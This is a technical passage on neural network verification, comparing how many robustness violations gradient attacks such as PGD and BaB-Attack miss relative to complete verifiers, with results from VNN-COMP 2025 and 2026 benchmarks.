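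Under the competition's rules, only a valid counterexample can overturn a proof. Since none was available, any tool that answered "unsat" on all 200 instances would have received the same full marks, whether or not it had proved anything. The scores are therefore no evidence for or against the 77 proofs by which ACT exceeded α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may all be correct, since verifiers differ widely in how well they handle attention, and most of these properties had already withstood a strong attack when the benchmark was built. ACT also tests itself for unsoundness by running sampled inputs through the network and checking that the results lie within its computed bounds. This can reveal a wrong bound but can't show that all the bounds are right.

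A valid counterexample would refute one of the proofs, and a proof tree that an independent program could check would confirm one. Benchmarks with known answers offer a more indirect test. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them solvable, so the false properties are known in advance. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions, which would let them penalise a false proof even if no other tool finds the counterexample.

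## Controlled comparisons of complete verifiers with gradient attacks

Researchers can count the violations an attack misses only if they know which properties are false. A complete verifier determines this whenever it finishes, so several teams have run attacks and verifiers on the same images and compared the results. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2022. Attacks and verifiers have both improved since, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiments still show why attacks fail and which failures disappear with more effort.

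### How close attacks come to the nearest violation

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check how much closer an adversarial example could be than the one an attack had found. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed radius as PGD does. It uses gradient descent to minimise

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot g(x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the original image $x$ and the changed image $x'$, and $c$ is a weight. The function $g$ is 0 once the label the attacker wants has the highest score, and otherwise measures how far that label is behind.

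The network had to be tiny because Reluplex was slow. It had three layers of 24 neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues picked 10 images and tried to make the network give each one each of the nine wrong labels, which took 90 searches. Each search started from the attack's result and repeatedly used Reluplex to test whether a closer adversarial example existed, until it had narrowed the minimum distance to a range less than 0.001 wide. They repeated the experiment on a version of the network with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples that an attack generates during training.

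| Network | Distance measure | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Mean minimum distance | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| adversarially trained | largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| adversarially trained | sum of all changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On the ordinary network, only 6 searches with the summed distance finished, too few for a useful average.

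Carlini and colleagues took these results as support for Mądry and colleagues' hypothesis that no gradient-based attack will do much better than the existing ones. But the attack did much worse than its average in many cases, where the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%. In the worst cases, the gradient initially led away from the nearest example for most target labels, and the attack converged to a worse local minimum. Gradient descent did find the nearest example when it started a small step towards it from the original image, but random steps hardly helped.

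The overshoot was about the same on both networks, so adversarial training had not merely made close adversarial examples harder for this attack to find. Across the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. In 7 of the 35, however, it reduced that distance, by 12.8% on average.

An overshoot of 12% affects few robustness questions. Suppose the nearest violation is 0.100 away and an attack gets no closer than 0.112. The attack succeeds at a radius of 0.15, and no violation exists at 0.05. The attack misses a violation only if the radius lies between 0.100 and 0.112.

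### Violations that PGD missed at a fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues counted the violations that PGD missed by running it and their mixed-integer verifier on the full test sets for handwritten digits and small colour images, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The verifier found more violations than PGD on all 11 combinations of network and radius.

The error rates below include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unperturbed. The last column excludes these images and gives the share of the verifier's violations that PGD missed. "Certified" training minimises a proven bound on the worst-case loss.

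| Network and training | Radius | Error on unchanged images | Error found by PGD | Error found by verifier | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 7% |
| digits, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| digits, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3% |
| digits, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
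| digits, one layer of 500, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 28% |
| digits, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| digits, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 34% |
| digits, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| digits, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
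| colour, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 15% |
| colour, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 18% |

The verifier settled every image in five of these rows, which are the network with two layers of 200 and the small convolutional digit networks with certified training. In the other rows it ran out of time on some images, so PGD may have missed more adversarial examples than the table shows. The uncertainty is largest for the network with one layer of 500, whose true error could lie anywhere between 14.36% and 30.81%.

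The share of violations that PGD missed depends heavily on the network and the radius. In the worst row of the table, the verifier found violations for 976 images that had withstood PGD. But the table compares the verifier with only one version of PGD, so it can't show how many of these images would withstand a stronger attack.

### Why the misses cluster near the radius

Tjeng and colleagues then examined which violations PGD misses. They took four of the digit networks, which shared an architecture and had certified training for radii from 0.1 to 0.4, and grouped the images by distance to the nearest adversarial example. PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius.

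PGD finds a violation only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues expected there to be more such points when the nearest violation is close to the original input, because more of the region then violates the property.

A small violating area alone doesn't make PGD fail. If the margin were a linear function of the input, PGD would reach the same worst corner from every start, however small the violating area around it. PGD fails because a real network's margin has several local minima. When the radius is much larger than the distance to the nearest violation, many of these minima are violations, and PGD can succeed by reaching any of them. But perhaps only the lowest minimum is a violation when the nearest violation lies just inside the radius, so PGD has to reach that one.

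The one-input network from the earlier sections shows the effect. In the region $[-1, 1]$, only the left end violates the property, and 10% of random starts lead there. In $[-1.3, 1.3]$, the right end violates it too, with a margin of $-0.04$, and 69% of random starts lead to a violation.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a gradient attack missing a counterexample. They attacked an image of an 8 with 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. A small convolutional network still classified the worst image PGD found as an 8, but an exhaustive search over the same region found an image that the network classified as a 2.

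PGD can miss such a point for two reasons. The gradient may be misleading and take nearly every start to a harmless local minimum, where extra steps don't help. The fixed step size may also carry the attack past the point. Suppose the violations along one coordinate lie between 0.42 and 0.44, and the attack takes steps of 0.1 from 0.38. It jumps to 0.48, returns to 0.38 and repeats this until it runs out of steps. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the same thing can happen around a small corner of the region, with the projection pushing some pixels back to their limits after each step. Smaller steps fix this problem, and AutoAttack's versions of PGD reduce the step size automatically. A misleading gradient requires a better starting point or a different kind of search.

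PGD's success depends on more than the distance to the nearest violation. At the same distance, PGD did better on networks trained for a smaller radius, as long as the distance was well below that radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have as many violations as possible just inside the radius, which would make it look robust to PGD even though it isn't.

### How BaB-Attack turns a verifier's search into an attack

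*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack for images on which gradient attacks and verifiers both fail. It searches combinations of ReLU states instead of the space of images. Once a combination is fixed, the problem is linear, so the search within that combination can't get stuck in a local minimum.

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already proposed an attack that optimises directly over the network's linear pieces, because mixed-integer programs for finding the nearest adversarial example didn't scale to large networks. BaB-Attack also uses a verifier's bounds to choose which pieces to search. Its two parallel searches share a pool of near misses, images whose margin is positive but close to 0. A version of PGD that produces varied outputs fills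 the pool at the start.

One search begins with no ReLU fixed and runs on a graphics processor. It splits on eight ReLUs at once, which gives 256 branches, and α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The search drops the branches with a positive bound and draws a limited number of the others at random, without picking any twice. A branch with a negative bound $b$ has a weight of

$$e^{-0.1\,b},$$

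so a branch with a bound of $-12$ is about 2.7 times as likely to be the next one drawn as a branch with a bound of $-2$. The search then splits each chosen branch on eight more ReLUs and repeats the process. This technique is called beam search.

A verifier typically splits the branch with the worst bound first, which produces a wide and shallow tree. Beam search goes deep quickly because it discards the branches it doesn't select. After five rounds, each remaining branch has 40 fixed ReLUs.

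BaB-Attack passes promising branches to a mixed-integer solver while some ReLUs are still unfixed. The solver has far fewer combinations left to examine, and BaB-Attack reduces them further by fixing every ReLU that has the same state in all the near misses. This step, called diving, can miss a real violation in which one of these ReLUs has the other state.

The other search runs on ordinary processor cores and starts from a near miss. It fixes each ReLU whose state is the same across the pool and uses a mixed-integer solver to choose the states of the others again. If the network still classifies the resulting image correctly, the image joins the pool as a candidate for another round. Running PGD again from the near miss doesn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack has already lowered its margin as far as it could. The solver can change many ReLU states at once, even if the margin would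 rise between the old combination and the new one.

Because it abandons branches, BaB-Attack can't prove that an image is robust. Returning to those branches later would make the method complete, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect this to take too much time and memory on most networks.

### What BaB-Attack found after PGD and AutoAttack had failed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on eight networks with 10,000 test images each. They first ran two strong versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and then AutoAttack. They then tried to prove the remaining images robust with α,β-CROWN. An image counted as a hard instance only if all these attempts failed.

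BaB-Attack and a mixed-integer program each had eight CPU cores and up to one hour per hard instance, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The mixed-integer program used tight bounds from α-CROWN, which made it much stronger than the original version by Tjeng and colleagues. The times below are averages that exclude timeouts.

| Network | Radius | Attacks succeeded | Proved robust | Hard instances | Mixed-integer program | BaB-Attack |
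|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, digits | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 in 66 s | 20 in 36 s |
| B, digits | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 in 2,210 s | 32 in 167 s |
| C, colour | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 in 989 s | 3 in 55 s |
| D, colour | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 in 867 s | 1 in 96 s |
| E, colour | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 in 1,852 s | 6 in 108 s |
| F, colour | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 in 938 s | 26 in 66 s |
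| G, colour | 2/255 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | – | – |
| H, colour | 8/255 | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | – | – |

On networks A to F, BaB-Attack found violations for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances (2.8%), and the mixed-integer program found them for 56. PGD and AutoAttack found none, because the hard instances are by definition those on which both attacks fail. BaB-Attack was about twice as fast as the mixed-integer program on the smallest network and 9 to 18 times as fast on the others.

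Six more attacks, some with extra steps and restarts, found few violations. The best was Square, a random search that uses no gradients, which found 7. A setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute found 2. These attacks were much faster than BaB-Attack, taking 12 seconds or less per image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend running simple attacks first and saving BaB-Attack for the cases they leave unsolved.

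The gradient-based suite had already found 13,430 violations on the same six networks, so the 88 it missed are only 0.7% of all those found. The true share could be higher, because most of the 3,200 hard instances remain undecided. If all 3,200 were violations, the suite would have missed 19%. On the images where BaB-Attack also failed, it usually reached lower margins than the other attacks. These images are therefore less robust than they appeared under the other attacks, though many may still have no violation within the radius.

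It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the verifier's bounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues switched off parts of the attack on the two digit-recognition networks.

| Version | Violations found, network A | Violations found, network B |
|---|---|---|
| beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| beam search with the verifier's bounds | 16 | 6 |
| the same, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| bounds and search from near misses | 20 | 31 |
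| full attack | 20 | 32 |

The bounds doubled the number of violations on network A but added only 2 on network B. On network B, most of the gain came from searching around near misses, and this search started from PGD's output. BaB-Attack therefore supports combining gradients with integer search more than replacing one with the other. Its team has integrated it into α,β-CROWN.

### How much a stronger attack closes the gap

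Networks G and H are the two colour-image networks from the study by Tjeng and colleagues, listed at the bottom of the earlier table. Here, a different team attacked them with far more effort. The counts below exclude images that the networks already misclassified.

| Method | Network G | Network H |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 909 | 359 |
| mixed-integer verifier, Tjeng and colleagues | 1,070 | 436 |
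| strong PGD and AutoAttack, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 1,071 | 463 |

On network G, the stronger attacks missed no violations, since α,β-CROWN proved all the other images robust. On network H, they missed at most one and found more than the mixed-integer verifier had, because it had run out of time on some images. The gap between PGD and the verifier on these two networks therefore came entirely, or almost entirely, from using too weak an attack.

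An unsuccessful run with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each takes at least 500,000 gradient steps, 250 times as many as in the example by Gowal and colleagues.

More restarts help only if the basin of attraction is large enough. If a basin covers 0.6% of the region, 500 random starts have only a 1 in 20 chance of all missing it, so the violations that BaB-Attack found probably have smaller basins than that, at least for the versions of PGD tested.

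This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Carlini and colleagues that random steps hardly helped, because they were looking for the nearest adversarial example, whereas an attack at a fixed radius can stop at any violation within that radius.

Changing the attack's objective can also help more than repeating the same run. AutoAttack's targeted versions of PGD, which aim at particular wrong labels, are very effective but need a lot of computation. The untargeted versions are faster but weaker. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) developed a fast untargeted version that is almost as effective as the targeted one. It starts with the usual training loss, then switches to a loss based on the ratio between differences in the scores. Such improvements reduce the computation needed to find violations that a basic PGD run misses, but they don't show how many remain after the best attack.

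### Does the gap persist on larger networks?

Network size is a poor predictor of how many images remain undecided. Network H has 107,496 ReLUs and one hard instance. Networks C, D, E and G share an architecture with 6,244 ReLUs and use the same radius, yet G has no hard instances and the other three have between 151 and 914. G had certified training, which makes proofs easier. The other three had adversarial training, which one of them combined with certified training. The gap therefore persists on fairly small networks if their training doesn't make them easy to verify.

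Choosing the radius in advance also affects the result, because the radius determines how many images have their nearest violation just inside it. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, avoid this choice by estimating a critical radius for each image, the largest one at which a complete verifier can prove the image robust. They query several radii in parallel. A proof at one radius makes the queries at smaller radii unnecessary, and a counterexample does the same for larger radii.

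On 11 of 12 ordinarily trained digit classifiers, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images. Such a distribution lets researchers estimate how many violations an attack would miss at any radius.

Suppose the logarithms of the critical radii have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attack always finds a violation 12% farther away than the nearest one. If the test radius equals the median critical radius, half of the images have a violation and the attack misses 18% of these. If the test radius is two standard deviations lower on the logarithmic scale, only 2.3% of the images have a violation, but the attack misses 43% of them. When violations are rare, most of them lie close to the test radius, so an attack may miss a large share of them even though few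 images are affected.

Real attacks don't overshoot by a constant percentage, and most of the adversarially trained networks in the study didn't follow a log-normal distribution. Adversarial training also generally made verification take more computation. Carlini and colleagues saw the opposite on their tiny network, where Reluplex finished 81 searches with adversarial training and 38 without it. They couldn't explain why.

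Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took so much computation for some networks that classify small colour images or traffic signs that timeouts limited the precision of the distributions. They note that current verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. When an attack on such a network fails, there is no exact answer to compare the result with. A successful attack still gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest violation, but without a proof of robustness at a slightly smaller radius, nobody can tell whether that limit is 12% or several times too high.

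## How often competition instances end in a counterexample

The controlled comparisons used image classifiers and tested only robustness properties. VNN-COMP is broader, and its 30 benchmarks in 2026 included networks for aircraft, power grids, databases and chatbots. The published results show which properties each tool proved and which it found to be violated.

### How the competition works

In the spring, tool developers, academics and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. The teams submit their tools in July, and the organisers run them. Every tool starts from the same ONNX files for the networks and VNN-LIB files for the properties. The organisers rent machines of equal cost from Amazon, and each team picks one of three types: 64 processor cores without a GPU, 8 cores with a GPU, or 32 cores with a GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the 32-core type.

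Brix and colleagues report that the competition has had two tracks since 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. The competitors therefore decide which benchmarks count in the main ranking. Members of competing teams also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven.

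The table shows the answers of α,β-CROWN, which won the regular track in both years.

| Year and track | Instances | Violation found (sat) | Property proved (unsat) | Open | Sat share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, regular | 2,699 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 124 | 42% |
| 2025, extended | 749 | 115 | 491 | 143 | 19% |
| 2026, regular | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 209 | 37% |
| 2026, extended | 245 | 154 | 91 | 0 | 63% |

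Counterexamples thus make up more than a third of the winner's answers in the regular track. The properties in the 209 open instances from 2026 could each be true or false, so between about 35% and 41% of all 3,373 properties are false.

The regular track's share of solved instances with a violation fell from 42% to 37% because eight benchmarks joined the track in 2026, and only 16% of their solved instances had a violation. The sixteen benchmarks that were in the track in both years had a combined share of 42% each time, so the fall doesn't mean that the networks became safer. Seven of the eight added benchmarks had been in the extended track the year before, and their departure helped raise that track's share from 19% to 63%.

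A new file format also contributed to the jump. Ladner and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network, which the old format could not. Four of the six extended benchmarks exist only in the new format. α,β-CROWN found violations in 120 of the 200 instances in those four benchmarks, including all 50 in Monotonic ACAS Xu and all 50 in Smart Turn Multimodal.

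The tools didn't agree on every instance. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck reported violations of 17. Neither received a penalty, so at least one property counts as both proved and violated. The 2026 tolerance rule allows this when a counterexample is borderline.

### The weight of safeNLP

One regular benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 662 of the 1,182 counterexamples in 2026. Excluding it lowers the sat share of solved instances from 37% to 25% in 2026 and from 42% to 29% in 2025.

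safeNLP is so large because of a rule about running time. The time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to no more than six hours. With a limit of 20 seconds each, 1,080 instances fit. VGGNet16, a benchmark about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, allows 20 minutes per instance on average and has only 18. A total over all instances therefore gives the most weight to benchmarks with short time limits, which suit small networks. The competition's ranking avoids this by giving every benchmark the same weight. By benchmark, the sat share of solved instances in 2026 ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 21%.

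The safeNLP instances come from two collections of sentences, one about users asking a chatbot whether it is human and the other about medical questions. For each sentence, the benchmark's proposers generated variants with the same meaning and turned each into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box that contains all these embeddings. The property holds if a classifier with 128 ReLUs assigns every point in the box to the right class.

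α,β-CROWN found violations in 61% of the boxes. This is not the rate at which rewording a sentence fools the classifier, because each box also contains all the points between the variants. Nothing guarantees that any sentence has the embedding that the verifier returns.

### How proposers choose the instances

Many proposers filter their instances or fix the answers in advance. The results in this table are those of α,β-CROWN in 2026.

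| Benchmark | How the proposers chose the instances | Sat | Unsat | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | removed images that PGD breaks and images that are easy to prove robust | 0 | 123 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | removed easy proofs, kept about 18% with adversarial examples | 33 | 127 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | similar to CIFAR-100 | 38 | 139 | 23 |
| ml4acopf | adjusted the perturbations until a simple PGD attack failed | 6 | 62 | 1 |
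| SAT ReLU | encoded 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | hid counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| TLLVerifyBench | drew random limits for the output | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | used five radii for each image | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| Relusplitter | rewrote networks from older benchmarks to make them harder to verify | 24 | 96 | 0 |

The two filters for image benchmarks change the share of instances with a counterexample in opposite directions. Suppose a basic bound proves 600 of 1,000 images robust, PGD finds counterexamples for 250, and 150 remain undecided. At least 25% of the images have a counterexample. Removing the 600 images proved robust raises this to at least 62.5%. Removing the 250 images with known counterexamples as well leaves only the undecided ones, which may include few with counterexamples or none.

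For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team set the share of instances with counterexamples almost directly. It kept some images with adversarial examples so that the benchmark could expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. As a result, 33 of 200 images had violations in 2026 and 29 in 2025.

The ml4acopf benchmark has a different aim. Its networks predict how to run a power grid, and its properties limit how far a prediction may break physical and operating constraints. Its proposers varied the perturbation size and the permitted error, and used PGD to test whether a violation was easy to find. The final instances are ones where this simple attack fails, so the six violations are weak evidence of how often such a network fails under perturbations chosen for practical reasons.

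SoundnessBench changed its design between the two competitions. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, all 50 SoundnessBench instances that year had a counterexample by construction. The 2026 version has 60 instances, including at least 14 true properties.

TLLVerifyBench uses randomly generated networks with two inputs and one output. Each property requires the output to stay above or below a limit, with both the limit and the direction chosen at random. The proposer aimed for an equal chance that the limit falls inside or outside the network's output range. A property is always false if its limit falls inside the range, because some outputs lie on each side, and false half the time if the limit falls outside. About three quarters of the properties should therefore be false, and the proposer describes the benchmark as biased towards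 violations. But only 17 of 32 were false in 2025 and 12 of 32 in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled every instance in both years, so timeouts can't explain the shortfall. The method for drawing the limits probably doesn't produce the intended balance.

Some benchmarks count essentially the same violation several times. The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks, three images for each network and five radii for each image. A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found violations in 43 of the 45 instances, but these involve at most nine images.

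Relusplitter also repeats questions. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can change state, without changing its outputs, so a property that is false for the original network is false for every rewritten version. The 120 instances share 20 specifications. If each appears six times, the 24 violations come from only four specifications.

### A test set without filtering

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark can be compared with the full set of tasks it was filtered from. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, drew it from the 60,000 robustness tasks mentioned in the background section, which cover 10,000 images for each of six classifiers that he trained for robustness. Ladner and colleagues list how many images each network classified correctly, how many of those α,β-CROWN proved robust and how many timed out. Subtracting the last two counts from the first gives the number of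 images with an adversarial example, leaving out images that the network already misclassifies, which need no search.

| Images and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Adversarial example | Timed out | Adversarial share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 8,354 | 6,604 | 1,092 | 658 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 8,537 | 6,028 | 1,076 | 1,433 | 13% |
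| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 5,719 | 3,549 | 2,036 | 134 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 5,774 | 3,460 | 2,182 | 132 | 38% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 4,121 | 2,781 | 1,104 | 236 | 27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 4,189 | 2,835 | 953 | 401 | 23% |

These percentages describe how often typical test images have a violation for these networks and radii. The share depends on the radius and the data. It is nearly three times as high for the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 as for those at 2/255, although Kaulen trained each network for the radius at which he tested it. The share would probably be much higher for networks without robust training.

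For the competition, Kaulen picked ten instances per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken. Three of each ten had timed out, so timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original tasks. At the competition, α,β-CROWN found 11 violations, proved 27 properties and left 22 unresolved. This selection works well for measuring progress on hard instances, but we can no longer infer from the 11 violations how common violations are.

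### Benchmarks drawn from applications

To estimate how often deployed networks violate their properties, we would need a representative sample of them and the requirements their developers actually set. VNN-COMP has no such sample, and the closest substitute is a handful of its benchmarks that model real applications. α,β-CROWN settled every instance of the following five benchmarks in both years.

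| Benchmark | What the networks do | False in 2025 | False in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | issue collision-avoidance advisories | 47 of 186 | 47 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 23 of 62 | 17 of 62 |
| LSNC-ReLU | control a simulated quadrotor drone | 12 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| LinearizeNN | steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
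| NN4Sys | look up database records, estimate query sizes and adjust video quality | 0 of 194 | 0 of 194 |

The ACAS Xu count is the same every time because the networks and rules don't change. The competition checks four of the ten rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Most of the 47 violations concern the rule about slow, distant intruders. Katz and colleagues had already disproved that rule on 35 networks, and its violations turned out to be acceptable. Leaving it out removes 45 instances and at least 35 violations, so at most 12 of the remaining 141 instances, or 9%, have a violation.

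Other ACAS Xu benchmarks have very different shares of false properties. In the 2026 extended track, every property in Monotonic ACAS Xu was false, while α,β-CROWN found only 4 violations in the 50 instances of Isomorphic ACAS Xu. The share therefore depends at least as much on the properties being checked as on the networks.

Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics. The three networks take sensor data from an aircraft component and estimate how long it will last. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when sensor values change. Others require it to move in the right direction when a value rises or falls, or to stay within an expected range for certain inputs. To test the limits on change, the company varies between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Varying 16 inputs by 40% is a much harsher test than varying two by 5%, so the number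 of violations depends on how many instances of each the benchmark contains.

A script generates many of the Collins properties around randomly chosen test data, which probably explains why the number of violations fell from 23 to 17. Two random draws of 62 could easily differ that much by chance. Seven tools each settled all 62 instances in 2026 and got the same results, so 17 is a reliable count for those properties. However, both this count and the ACAS Xu count, which comes from an early prototype, describe research networks under conditions that the benchmarks' proposers chose.

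## What a plain gradient attack found and missed at the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP publishes each tool's answer and running time for every instance, but not whether the answer came from an initial gradient attack or from the main search. We therefore can't tell from the published results how many of the 1,182 violations that α,β-CROWN found in the 2026 regular track a gradient attack alone would have found. We can estimate the number, though, because one entrant that year consists of little more than such an attack.

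### SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool by Konstantin Kaulen. It runs PGD and, if PGD finds no violation, computes a CROWN bound and then an α-CROWN bound. If neither bound proves the property, it returns "unknown". It never splits a region or a ReLU, so every violation it reports comes from PGD. It ran on 64 processor cores without a GPU. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Kaulen says he entered it partly to measure what non-experts can achieve with modest hardware and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good verifiers from simple ones.

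SuperSimple finished ninth of 13, largely because it proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. But it found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN and slightly more than NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall. It did so despite having no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks.

According to the *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021), that year's competition gave a tool the full 10 points for a violation only if random tests or a simple attack had failed to find one. The 2026 rules made no such distinction.

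### PGD's share of the violations

SuperSimple has results on 14 benchmarks where at least one tool found a violation. The table compares its total with that of the best tool on each benchmark.

| Benchmarks included | SuperSimple | Best tool on each | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 14 | 1,007 | 1,088 | 93% |
| without SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench | 973 | 993 | 98% |
| also without safeNLP | 311 | 331 | 94% |

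SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are artificial tests of verifiers. In SAT ReLU, an input is a violation only if its coordinates are all 0 or 1 and together solve a logic puzzle. SuperSimple found 34 of the 50 violations in SAT ReLU. It also received 14 penalties, so it may have found more violations but returned inputs that failed the check. safeNLP raises the total instead, because SuperSimple found all 662 of its violations.

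Of the 20 violations missing from the second row, nine are in ACAS Xu, six in ml4acopf, four in TinyImageNet and one in CORA, a set of image classifiers proposed by the team behind the CORA verifier. The six in ml4acopf are weak evidence about PGD in general, because the proposers had adjusted that benchmark until a simple PGD attack failed.

These figures compare counts, which can hide differences in which violations each tool found. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 11 violations, but not the same 11. The instance list contains 12 violations in total, which raises the number SuperSimple missed to 21. There may also be violations that no tool found. At most 112 properties in these 12 benchmarks remain unsettled. If all were false, PGD's share would fall from 98% to 88%.

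### Did branching find what PGD missed?

Another tool's attack could still have found a violation that SuperSimple missed. The running times on ACAS Xu suggest that α,β-CROWN's attack found such violations there.

SuperSimple appears to have run its attack for about six seconds per instance. Its fastest proofs, which needed only a bound that was quick to compute after the attack, took 6.5 seconds. It found its 38 violations after 0.2 to 6.1 seconds. Six of them took more than four seconds, so a longer attack would probably have found more.

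α,β-CROWN found all 47 violations within 0.51 seconds each, including the nine that SuperSimple missed. Its proofs on this benchmark took about 0.3 seconds if the first bound was enough and at least 1.4 seconds otherwise. The nine violations thus almost certainly came from the attack that α,β-CROWN runs after the first bound. In the ACAS Xu configuration described earlier, this attack starts from 10,000 points. The verifier n2v, which also begins with PGD, found three of the nine in less than 0.1 seconds each.

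Two other tools do seem to have found violations by searching. NeuralSAT took about 17 seconds on each of two ACAS Xu violations and less than two seconds on each of the other 42 it found. Since it attacks first, it probably found the two slow ones through its clause-learning search. SuperSimple missed one of them and found the other in 1.2 seconds. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, took 49 seconds to find the violation that SuperSimple missed and 36 seconds for another of the nine, but only about 0.35 seconds for nearly all the rest. A search can find violations that a weak attack misses, but a stronger attack found the same ones in about half a second.

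The differences on Challenging Certified Training seem to come more from luck with starting points than from branching. Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find the twelfth violation, which α,β-CROWN never found, but it missed one that SuperSimple found in 2.7 seconds. SuperSimple also took less than two seconds each to find two violations that took α,β-CROWN 39 and 56 seconds on a machine with a GPU.

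We can't tell from the counts alone whether an attack or a search found the five violations in TinyImageNet and CORA. Matching each violation to the published running times for its instance would at least show whether the successful tools found it early or late.

### What α,β-CROWN did with the rest

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the instances where SuperSimple's plain attack failed to find a violation. It excludes the two artificial tests.

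| Benchmark | Left after PGD | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 418 | 418 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 167 | 127 | 0 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 165 | 139 | 3 | 23 |
| ACAS Xu | 148 | 139 | 9 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 121 | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| Relusplitter | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CORA | 54 | 25 | 1 | 28 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 49 | 27 | 0 | 22 |
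| three others | 129 | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 1,416 | 1,283 | 19 | 114 |

For TinyImageNet and CORA, the figures assume that α,β-CROWN found every violation that SuperSimple found.

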